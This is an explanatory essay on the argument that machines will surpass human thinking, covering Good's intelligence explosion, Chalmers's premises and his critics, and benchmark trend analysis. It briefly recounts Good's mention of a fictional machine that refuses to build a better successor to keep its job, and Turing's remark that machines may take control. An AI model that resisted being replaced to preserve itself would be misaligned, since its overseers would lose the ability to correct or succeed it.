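# Will Machines Think Better Than Humans? The Argument from Continued Progress and Its Critics

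## The argument and the questions it raises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks which take thought when people do them: playing chess, say, or proving a theorem, or writing a computer program. Machines have become better at many such tasks since the middle of the twentieth century, and many people have concluded that machines will one day think better than humans do. The reasoning is an extrapolation. It takes a record of past progress and extends it beyond the human level. In numbered steps, the extrapolation argument runs:

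1. Machines have kept improving at tasks that take thought.
2. The improvement will continue.
3. Nothing stops it at the human level.
4. So machines will think better than humans.

The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives a short version of the argument. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago, and the essay predicts that they will build a lead in chess and driving over another twenty years. It calls the human level "a minor pit stop" and argues that there is no reason in principle why technology design or general reasoning should turn out differently.

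Premise 1 is a claim about past progress, and one current measure of that progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Globaia's summary of METR's figures, the horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

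Premise 2 is a prediction, and its supporters have based it on different trends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil started from computing power, which had doubled about every two years since 1970. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field's moral questions, agrees with Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth, but sees an obvious weakness in treating processing power as intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, appealed more loosely to the idea that computer technology "always advances". He also noted that one method after another had produced optimistic forecasts and then a period of disappointment.

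Premise 3 concerns the human level itself. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, defends the premise by looking for tasks on which people are already close to the best possible performance. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no machine could do much better than a person at choosing lunch from a menu. Go leaves more room for improvement, and AI Impacts suspects that many other tasks do too, though it says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much. The group also notes that brains evolved under limits on energy use and head size that machines do not share. Chalmers points out that someone who rejects premise 3 could hold that humans sit at a peak of intelligence with no easy path upward, or that the human ability to build minds happens to run out at exactly the human level. He finds neither idea very plausible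 but does not rule either out.

### Four separate questions

People who disagree about the conclusion are often disagreeing about different things. Some critics hold that "smarter than humans" has no meaning at all. To think "better than humans" suggests that minds can be ranked from worse to better, and Müller observes that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to assume this without discussing intelligence at any length. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had given a whole talk on the subject while refusing to define the levels of machine intelligence he was discussing. Chalmers's printed paper does define them, but as levels on a measure of intelligence whose existence he assumes for simplicity, which leaves open whether such a measure exists.

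Even if the conclusion is meaningful, continued improvement alone does not establish it, because a machine can keep improving without ever reaching a given level. A system might score 40, then 60, 70, 75 and 77.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. It would improve forever and never reach 80. If the best human scored 100, the first two premises would be true and the conclusion false. Premise 3 therefore has to rule out any ceiling at or below the human level.

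A person can also accept the whole argument and expect no sudden change when machines start to think better than humans, because none of the premises involves one. People who expect one usually rely on an extra claim, that machines will design better machines, which will design better ones in turn. The statistician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

Whether the change would be fundamental depends on its consequences, not its speed. An abrupt change can be trivial. AI Impacts says in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that it left out measures that were almost certain to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. Farming, by contrast, took thousands of years to spread but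 changed most of human life. So a forecaster can, without contradiction, expect machines to surpass people gradually, with no visible jump, and still regard this as the largest change in history, while another expects a jump and thinks it will matter about as much as the pocket calculator did.

### What "thinking" has to mean

In this argument, "thinking" means performance on tasks that require thought in people. A chess program that beats the world champion thinks better about chess in this sense, whether or not it is conscious or understands that it is playing a game.

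Chalmers adopts this sense to avoid a dispute about machine minds. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could copy human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on it, because his stipulated measure of intelligence covers only behaviour and dispositions to behave, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world, he argues, whether or not they had minds. Müller's survey of how people use AI is similarly neutral, since the ethical problems he describes would remain even if AI were only the latest form of automation.

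In the performance sense, the argument can't be used to decide whether such machines could suffer or would deserve rights. This sense also leaves open whether speed counts. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so for him a machine that reasons just as a person does, only a thousand times faster, is no more intelligent. AI Impacts counts doing a task faster or more cheaply as a way to improve on human performance. Anyone who claims that machines think better than humans should specify whether speed counts, because that may determine whether the claim is true for some tasks.

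### Comparing machines with people

"Better" also needs a careful definition. One system dominates another over a set of tasks if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. When neither dominates, as with a pocket calculator and a novelist, ranking them overall requires a composite scale, which combines scores on many tasks into a single number. Somebody has to choose the tasks and their weights.

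"Human level" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the average person or to the best one, and the span between a beginner and the best human, called the human range, is usually wide. A superhuman system does better than the best humans at a single task or a stated range of tasks. Over a wide range, this is a very high bar. AI Impacts points out that no single brain can match the best performer on every task, so the only existing thing that performs at "human level" on all of them is the human population taken together. The group's definition of superhuman AI therefore allows for a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and go well beyond it on some.

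Much of the evidence on how well machines perform comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. It might consist of 500 mathematics problems with known answers, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. People can attempt the same problems, so their scores can be compared with those of the machines.

People disagree about how much such a score can show. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay from 2026, accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better system but denies that the gap between two scores shows how much better. A pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is not necessarily 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who gets four. A system that scores zero may also still have some ability, and a system close to 100 per cent has almost no points left to gain,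 so its score will flatten even if the system keeps improving.

### Steady trends, accelerations and jumps

The invented scores below illustrate the differences between three patterns of progress. They are for an imaginary benchmark with no upper limit, on which a beginner scores 60 and the best human scores 100. The rows show the best machine's score each year under each pattern.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
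|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Acceleration | 80 | 81 | 84 | 89 | 96 | 105 | 116 |
| Discontinuity | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 155 | 160 | 165 |

In the steady series the machine gains 5 points every year, draws level with the best human in year 4 and is ahead in year 5. Without knowing that the best human scores 100, a reader could not tell from this row when the machine overtook people. At the same rate, the machine would have matched the beginner four years before the table starts, so it takes eight years to cross the human range. During those years it beats some people, then most, then all of them. A steady trend can pass the human level without a jump, so a forecast that machines will overtake humans does not by itself predict a sudden break.

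In the accelerating series, the yearly gains grow from 1 point to 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, so no single year marks the start of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a method for detecting accelerations with one clear starting point, and acknowledged that real ones might be more continuous.

The last row contains a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines this as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation. It measures the size in years, dividing the gain by the old yearly rate and subtracting the years that passed. The machine gains 60 points between years 3 and 4. At the old rate of 5 points a year, that is 12 years of progress in one, so the discontinuity is 11 years. In AI Impacts' own example, a measure stands at 600 units and is growing by 2 units a year, and five years later it stands at 800.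 That is 100 years of progress in 5, a 95-year discontinuity. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Because the calculation subtracts elapsed time, a sudden return to the old trend line after a century of stagnation does not count.

The accelerating series is far below these thresholds. By year 5 it has averaged 5 points a year, so the 11 points it gains in year 6 equal 2.2 years of progress at that rate, a discontinuity of 1.2 years. A jump also doesn't have to happen at the human level. A jump from 0 to 60 on the same benchmark would be as large as the one in the table but would only bring the machine to the beginner's level.

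Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. A score that doubles each year (10, 20, 40, 80, 160) accelerates when measured in points but is steady when measured in doublings. AI Impacts generally compares a new point with an exponential trend when the earlier record curves upward, so it does not count regular doubling as a series of jumps. The forum essay on y-axes argues that two of the most popular graphs of AI progress, one nearly straight and one curving upward, are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis. Changing the scale does not change the year in which a machine passes the best human on a single task, as long as the scores stay in the same order.

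Real records can also mix the patterns. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI performance and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models showed a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure. The starting date of a record also matters. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its combined index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, but its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration when the comparison includes earlier years.

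### Who argues about this, and why

For a long time, most discussion of the argument took place outside universities. In 2010 Chalmers regretted that nearly all of it had been in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. He could list only a few academic exceptions, including the economist Robin Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Bostrom, whose paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) appeared in a journal of futures studies. Philosophers have their own reason to study the argument, because assessing it requires them to be exact about what intelligence is and how it relates to values.

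AI researchers and computer scientists disagree about whether the methods that produced past progress will keep producing it. A 2018 blog series from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) treats this partly as a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computing resources. The series finds it very plausible that designing better machines runs into diminishing returns.

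The question matters to economists because of its implications for work and wages. AI Impacts estimates that machines able to do most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and expects their builders to keep a substantial part of that value, as makers of other commercial software do. It infers that there is a strong incentive to build such machines, but considers this inference relatively uncertain because social or legal penalties for building them could cancel the incentive.

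Forecasters care as much about how steadily AI improves as about how far it gets. AI Impacts began collecting historical jumps in progress because the likelihood of one in AI affects which future scenarios are plausible and which research and precautions make most sense now. Governments and companies get years of visible warning from a steady trend but may get none before a jump. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion and the end of the human race among the dangers. He thinks even a small chance of such an explosion would justify working out what form it might take. Müller is more sceptical overall, but agrees that a risk of that size deserves discussion even from people who consider it very unlikely.

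## Good's ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's version of the argument

Alan Turing made an early forecast of superhuman machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. Turing (1951) described how intelligent computers might learn and improve, and thought it probable that once this had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, also quotes his conclusion that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Turing was more cautious in another 1951 warning, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. He said that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still turn off the power.

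In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. No such machine existed at the time. A few years earlier, Good (1962) had described programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems. One of them showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle as congruent with its own mirror image, but he admitted that the programs had produced little really original thought.

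Good's definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time and requires it to outperform them at every one, so it does not need a single scale of intelligence. Suppose the activities were chess, proving theorems and writing novels, and a machine beat every human at the first two but wrote worse novels than the best novelist. A composite scale might rank the machine above or below the novelist, depending on how the activities were weighted, but under Good's definition it would not be ultraintelligent.

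Taken literally, Good's definition is too strict for any machine to meet, because nothing could "far surpass" people at a game they already play perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe. A workable version would require the machine to be at least as good as the best human at every activity and far better wherever that is possible. Even this is more than the explosion requires, since Good's reasoning depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was superb at design could start the same process even if it was terrible at other activities, such as writing novels.

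Good did not explain why a machine that designs better than people could design something better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if the machine is a better designer than humans, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans can design. Humans designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. The argument still has a weakness, because Good compares the machine with "any man", while large teams build computers. A machine that designs better than every individual engineer may still design worse than several thousand engineers working together with good tools. Good expected close partnerships of people and machines to produce the best intellectual work until ultraintelligence arrived, so the machine would have to design better than those partnerships.

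### Whether machines get smarter by definition

Replacing machines only with smarter ones doesn't guarantee that one will eventually be smarter than a person. Each new machine would be smarter than the last by definition, but the series could keep rising and still stay below human intelligence.

The earlier series of 40, 60, 70, 75 and so on follows the rule but never reaches 80, well below the best human's 100. After *n* replacements the score is 80 − 40/2ⁿ, so the tenth replacement scores about 79.96.

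The missing premise is that the gains add up to more than the distance between today's machine and the best human. This "no-ceiling premise" is an exact form of the premise that nothing stops improvement at the human level. If the machine scores 75 and the best human scores 100, the gains have to total more than 25 points. Steady gains of any size satisfy the premise. At a tenth of a point a year, the machine matches the best human in 250 years. Shrinking gains sometimes satisfy it too. Gains of 1 point, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, although a machine making one such gain a year would need about 40 billion years to gain 25 points.

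The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris defended a version of the argument in a 2016 talk that seems to do without any premise about the size of the gains. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told his audience that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". He rested this on three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
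2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near one.

The levelling-off series is compatible with all three. The machines process information, they improve with every replacement, and the highest possible intelligence could be 1,000 on the same scale, yet they never pass 80. A high maximum doesn't show that machines will reach it. Harris is right that slow, steady progress reaches the human level as surely as fast progress, but "any progress" also includes gains that keep shrinking.

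Harris argues that matter can think flexibly across many subjects, because brains are made of atoms and do so. If he is right, no law of physics keeps physical systems below the human level. A particular engineering method can still stop improving well short of any physical limit, and Harris's argument gives no reason to expect that the methods people happen to find will be good enough. He also assumes that people will keep improving their machines, and says that only something like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact could stop technology from getting better generation after generation. This addresses the possibility that progress stops altogether, but not the possibility that each generation gets less out of its efforts than the last.

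### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's argument does not depend on a trend reaching the human level, so the levelling-off series is less of a threat to it. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

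1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers gives each step a loose deadline, allowing centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Each step also has an exception for defeaters, his term for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He stresses that a defeater is not simply anything that would stop superintelligence from arriving, since this would make the argument true by definition.

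For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. A working emulation of an average brain would be AI in his sense. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone asking how hard it is to produce will live on one of them, so its evolution on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems about the difficulty. They thought the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses was better evidence. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers kept the evolutionary argument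 but gave it a secondary role.

If the emulation argument works, it rules out a ceiling below the human level but not one at that level. The extension premise is therefore crucial to the question of whether machines will think *better* than people.

### The extension premise step by step

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) open their paper on the intelligence explosion with a joke by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge that sums up the extension premise. When people ask whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, Vinge suggests answering "Yes, but only briefly". Good had made a similar claim in terms of cost, in response to B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it could probably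 be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost", a figure for which he gave no calculation.

Chalmers's case starts from the observation that every computing product soon becomes obsolete. He sets it out as follows:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
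4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

By definition, people can easily improve an extendible method so that it yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that the claims about extending the method and getting AI+ follow immediately from this definition, which leaves only the claim that AI will come from an extendible method to defend.

The phrase "more intelligent systems" in that definition is ambiguous. It could mean systems more intelligent than the last one, or systems more intelligent than the best human. Suppose an average person scores 80 and the best human 100, and a method produces machines scoring 80, 85, 87.5 and 88.75, with the gains halving each time. Under the first meaning, the method is extendible at every stage and its first machine is already AI, but later machines only approach 90 and never become AI+. Under the second meaning, AI+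 does follow, but calling a method extendible then amounts to claiming that it will produce machines more intelligent than the best human, and that claim needs evidence beyond the definition.

Chalmers accepts that some methods of creating intelligence may not extend to creating greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is the standard way to create human-level intelligence, but couples can't produce geniuses by getting better at conceiving. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because making an accurate emulation more accurate brings it closer to the original brain without making it more intelligent. Emulation could still help indirectly, because researchers could run the emulated brains faster, modify them or study them to learn how thinking works. Chalmers therefore says that AI may come from a method that doesn't extend, as long as it soon leads to one that does.

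Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection process. Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott disputed this for all three methods. McDermott added that nobody can count on hardware to keep improving either, because breakthroughs in its design are unpredictable. Chalmers replied that he did not need a method that extends forever, and that "small finite extendibility is enough". This is a fair reply to the demand for unlimited extension, but how small the extension can be depends on where it starts. If the first AI is only as good as an average person, the method has to extend far enough to match the best human.

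Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, one of the methods Chalmers expected to be extendible. Researchers have improved it many times, which gives him some support. But those improvements came at earlier stages, and the premise is about whether the method can still be improved once it has reached the human level.

### Whether humans are already at the ceiling

Some might reject the extension premise on the grounds that little or no intelligence above the human level is possible. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to an upper limit so recently. McDermott himself thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Another objection is that gradual improvement might get stuck at a design that no small change can improve. Chalmers says this is less likely because designs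 can vary in an enormous number of ways, and that designers can also jump to a promising design quite different from the current one. These are judgements about what would be surprising, and nobody knows enough about the range of possible minds to check them.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more principled reason for thinking that people have no superiors. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares this with the universality of computers. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, so a newer model is faster and has more memory but cannot compute anything the old one could not. Deutsch thinks explanation likewise has no level above the universal one. If he is right, a machine could differ from a person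 only in such things as speed and memory, and people can increase their own by using computers.

In the performance sense of "thinking", speed and memory can matter a great deal. Two chess players may both be able to find the best move eventually, but the one who needs a century will lose the game. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so Harris imagines a machine that is no smarter than a team of university researchers but works that much faster. It would do about 20,000 years of human-level work in a week.

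That figure shouldn't be taken at face value, because making each component a million times faster doesn't make thinking a million times faster. Good had already estimated that computers would have a pulse rate about a million times the brain's, but he thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do a vast number of things at once, as the brain does.

Good also estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, a number that a machine of the early 1960s could already store. The difficult part was finding the right one at the right moment, which human memory does with what he called "near magic". Machine intelligence would also be easier to multiply, since a human expert takes decades to train, whereas a program can run on a second computer as soon as someone copies it there. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed the effects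 of a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers combines speed and numbers by imagining a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project.

This is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's rule that extra speed is not extra intelligence. He partly concedes the point in his reply, saying that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw and may be a matter of stipulation. Deutsch also points out that people can augment themselves. Chalmers, however, sets the human baseline at current standards and counts a brain with implants, or one extended by technology, as artificial, so a sufficiently augmented person would be AI+. If universality holds, it limits what machines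 could ever understand that people could not, but machines could still do better than unaided people at any task that has a deadline or needs more memory than a person has.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise corresponds to Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls the first machine above human level AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. Each later machine creates a successor that is better by at least δ, and after enough steps the result is AI++. Because every gain is at least δ, the series can't level off like 40, 60, 70, 75, where the gains keep shrinking.

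To explain why each machine should be able to manage another full step, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent better can design a successor that is 10 per cent better again, a starting score of 100 becomes 110, then 121, then 133.1. The score has grown a hundredfold by generation 49.

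Diminishing returns could prevent superintelligence. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent increase, then 2.5 per cent and so on. Starting from 100, the scores would be 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and they would never reach 122. If 100 is the score of the most intelligent human, these machines are superhuman from generation 1 and improve forever without becoming superintelligent. The extension premise could therefore be true even if the amplification premise is false.

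Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, whose brain differed only slightly from an average person's but who helped to produce the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. This comparison of two people at one moment doesn't show that the next improvement stays as easy to find once designers have used up the easier ones. A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks illustrated this weakness with a parody in which a "superteacher" teaches even better teachers, who teach better ones still, until there is a "teaching explosion", which hardly anyone expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may impose diminishing returns. A defender of Good's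 argument then has to show that designing machines is different, and researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems speed up AI research.

### How a logarithm can remove an explosion

The proportionality thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers remarks that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The table below shows imaginary machines whose score doubles with each generation. The logarithmic score counts how many times the original score has doubled. The bottom row gives the year each machine arrives if the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

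| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Logarithmic score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Year of arrival | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

Growth that looks explosive in points is again steady when measured in doublings, a logarithmic scale. On that scale, generation 2 scores twice as high as generation 1, but generation 3 scores only 1.5 times as high as generation 2, and generation 4 only 1.33 times as high as generation 3. The same machines therefore satisfy the proportionality thesis when measured in points but show diminishing returns when measured in doublings.

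Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit people's intuitive judgements well enough for "far greater than human intelligence" to mean what it seems to mean. This is of limited help, because few people have any intuition about whether one colleague is twice as clever as another. Thorstad (2024), who counts Chalmers among the defenders of the singularity hypothesis, describes it as the claim that machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators. That phrase has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen a scale on which ratios are meaningful.

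The arrival dates in the bottom row of the table get closer and closer to the end of year 4, and an unlimited number of generations fits in before then. Even the logarithmic score, which gains only 1 point per generation, would therefore pass every finite value within four years. Chalmers calls the processing-speed version of this a "speed explosion" and credits it to Solomonoff's 1985 article and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described it briefly in 1996. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point, though perhaps not until it was far beyond human capacity.

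The extension premise is easier to defend because it requires only that some machine rank above the best human, and rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Even ranking systems by intelligence assumes that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers knew that many researchers reject this assumption, so he restated the argument using specific capacities. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity G, where systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is a particular kind of reasoning.

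In the formal version, G′ is the highest level of G that a system can create. Suppose humans have a G of 100 and can create a program with a G of 110, so their G′ is 110. Chalmers requires that if one system has more G than another, the ratio between their G′ values is at least as large as the ratio between their G values. The new program has 1.1 times the G of humans, so its G′ must be at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. Its successor can create a program with a G of at least 133.1, and G can grow without limit.

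H need not grow as fast as G. Chalmers supposes that a hundredfold rise in H might require a thousandfold rise in G, which would take 73 generations at 10 per cent growth per generation. The argument also does not require unlimited growth, since G has to amplify itself only for enough generations to reach the level in question.

This version of the argument depends heavily on the connections between abilities. Chalmers thinks an explosion in programming ability is more likely to lead to one in scientific ability than one in happiness, and says intelligence may correlate well with calculation but less well with wisdom. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in machines. He suggests that programs that are no happier themselves might still be better at designing happy systems, which would be enough for an explosion in happiness.

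The restatement removes the need for a single measure of intelligence, but G still has the scale problem. A ratio of 1.1 in programming ability is meaningful only if programming ability has a scale with meaningful ratios. The narrower claim that machines will surpass people requires less of G. Each program has to be better than its maker, and the gains must not fade before H reaches the human level.

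### What the critics said

The symposium produced 26 articles, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012. By his count, about four wholeheartedly expected an intelligence explosion, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea outright. He complained that only three of those seven, McDermott, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, had engaged with his arguments in detail.

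McDermott raised the levelling-off problem, arguing that the series of machines reaches a limit if each improves on the last by an exponentially smaller amount. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because every step must be at least δ. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether a machine capable of the next full step will always exist. Chalmers agreed that this was the real issue. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. Their views were also closer than they sound, since McDermott accepted that there could be hundreds of machines above the human level, although he doubted that they would ever exceed us as far as we exceed mice.

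Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers belong to a class of machines that cannot create a machine of a higher class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers pointed out that intelligence varies enormously within a class. If humans belong to the same class as ordinary computers, that class includes mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it.

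Several critics doubted that machines would reach human-level intelligence. Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to emulate, and Chalmers replied that his argument allowed centuries for the work. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that designing a mind better than our own would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could produce intelligence without their designers understanding how the human mind works. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and the cybernetician Francis Heylighen stressed the body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied to both that designers could build in whatever intelligence turns out to need.

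Robin Hanson accepted all three premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He noted that average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and that culture develops too, so human intelligence will eventually reach any given level. Chalmers replied that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points, which might take people to AI+ but nowhere near AI++. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers was happy to accept such a measure, since an explosion in something humans care about would matter to them.

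Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was that human life may end before any of this happens. Chalmers had already listed disasters among his defeaters, so he could agree without giving up his conclusion. His own main doubt was about motivation. People might decide not to build such machines or forbid others to, and the machines might decline to build successors. Good had come across a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He thought a machine with that worry could gradually improve itself instead.

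### The dates people predicted

Chalmers's deadlines are long partly because earlier writers had chosen short ones. His paper lists four predictions, and two of the dates have passed.

| Who | Year of prediction | What they predicted | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Window still open |
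| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Not yet due |

The summary of Good's forecast is slightly unfair to him. He called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, and a forecaster who gives an event slightly better than even odds should expect to be wrong nearly half the time. Yudkowsky had extrapolated from trends in computer hardware, but by 2010 he had marked his article as obsolete and no longer endorsed either the date or the reasoning. Chalmers thought that hardware was a poor guide because the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

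Of the two dates still to come, Vinge's is more demanding because it requires superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil's requires only human-level AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the change and thought that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

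In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom argues that the failure of some past predictions is not a good reason to conclude that nobody will ever create artificial intelligence. The missed dates are a reason to be less confident in predictions extrapolated from hardware, but they are almost no evidence about the extension premise, which concerns what happens after machines reach the human level. That premise was not tested in 2000 or 2021, because machines still did not match humans across the full range of human thought.

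## Legg and Hutter's formula for machine intelligence

Chalmers assumed for simplicity that a measure of intelligence exists. Three years before his paper, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) had proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI and reduced them to one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically to give every agent a single score.

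An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. It takes turns with an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Nobody tells the agent the goal, so it has to learn it from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

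The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate, whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity.
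- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

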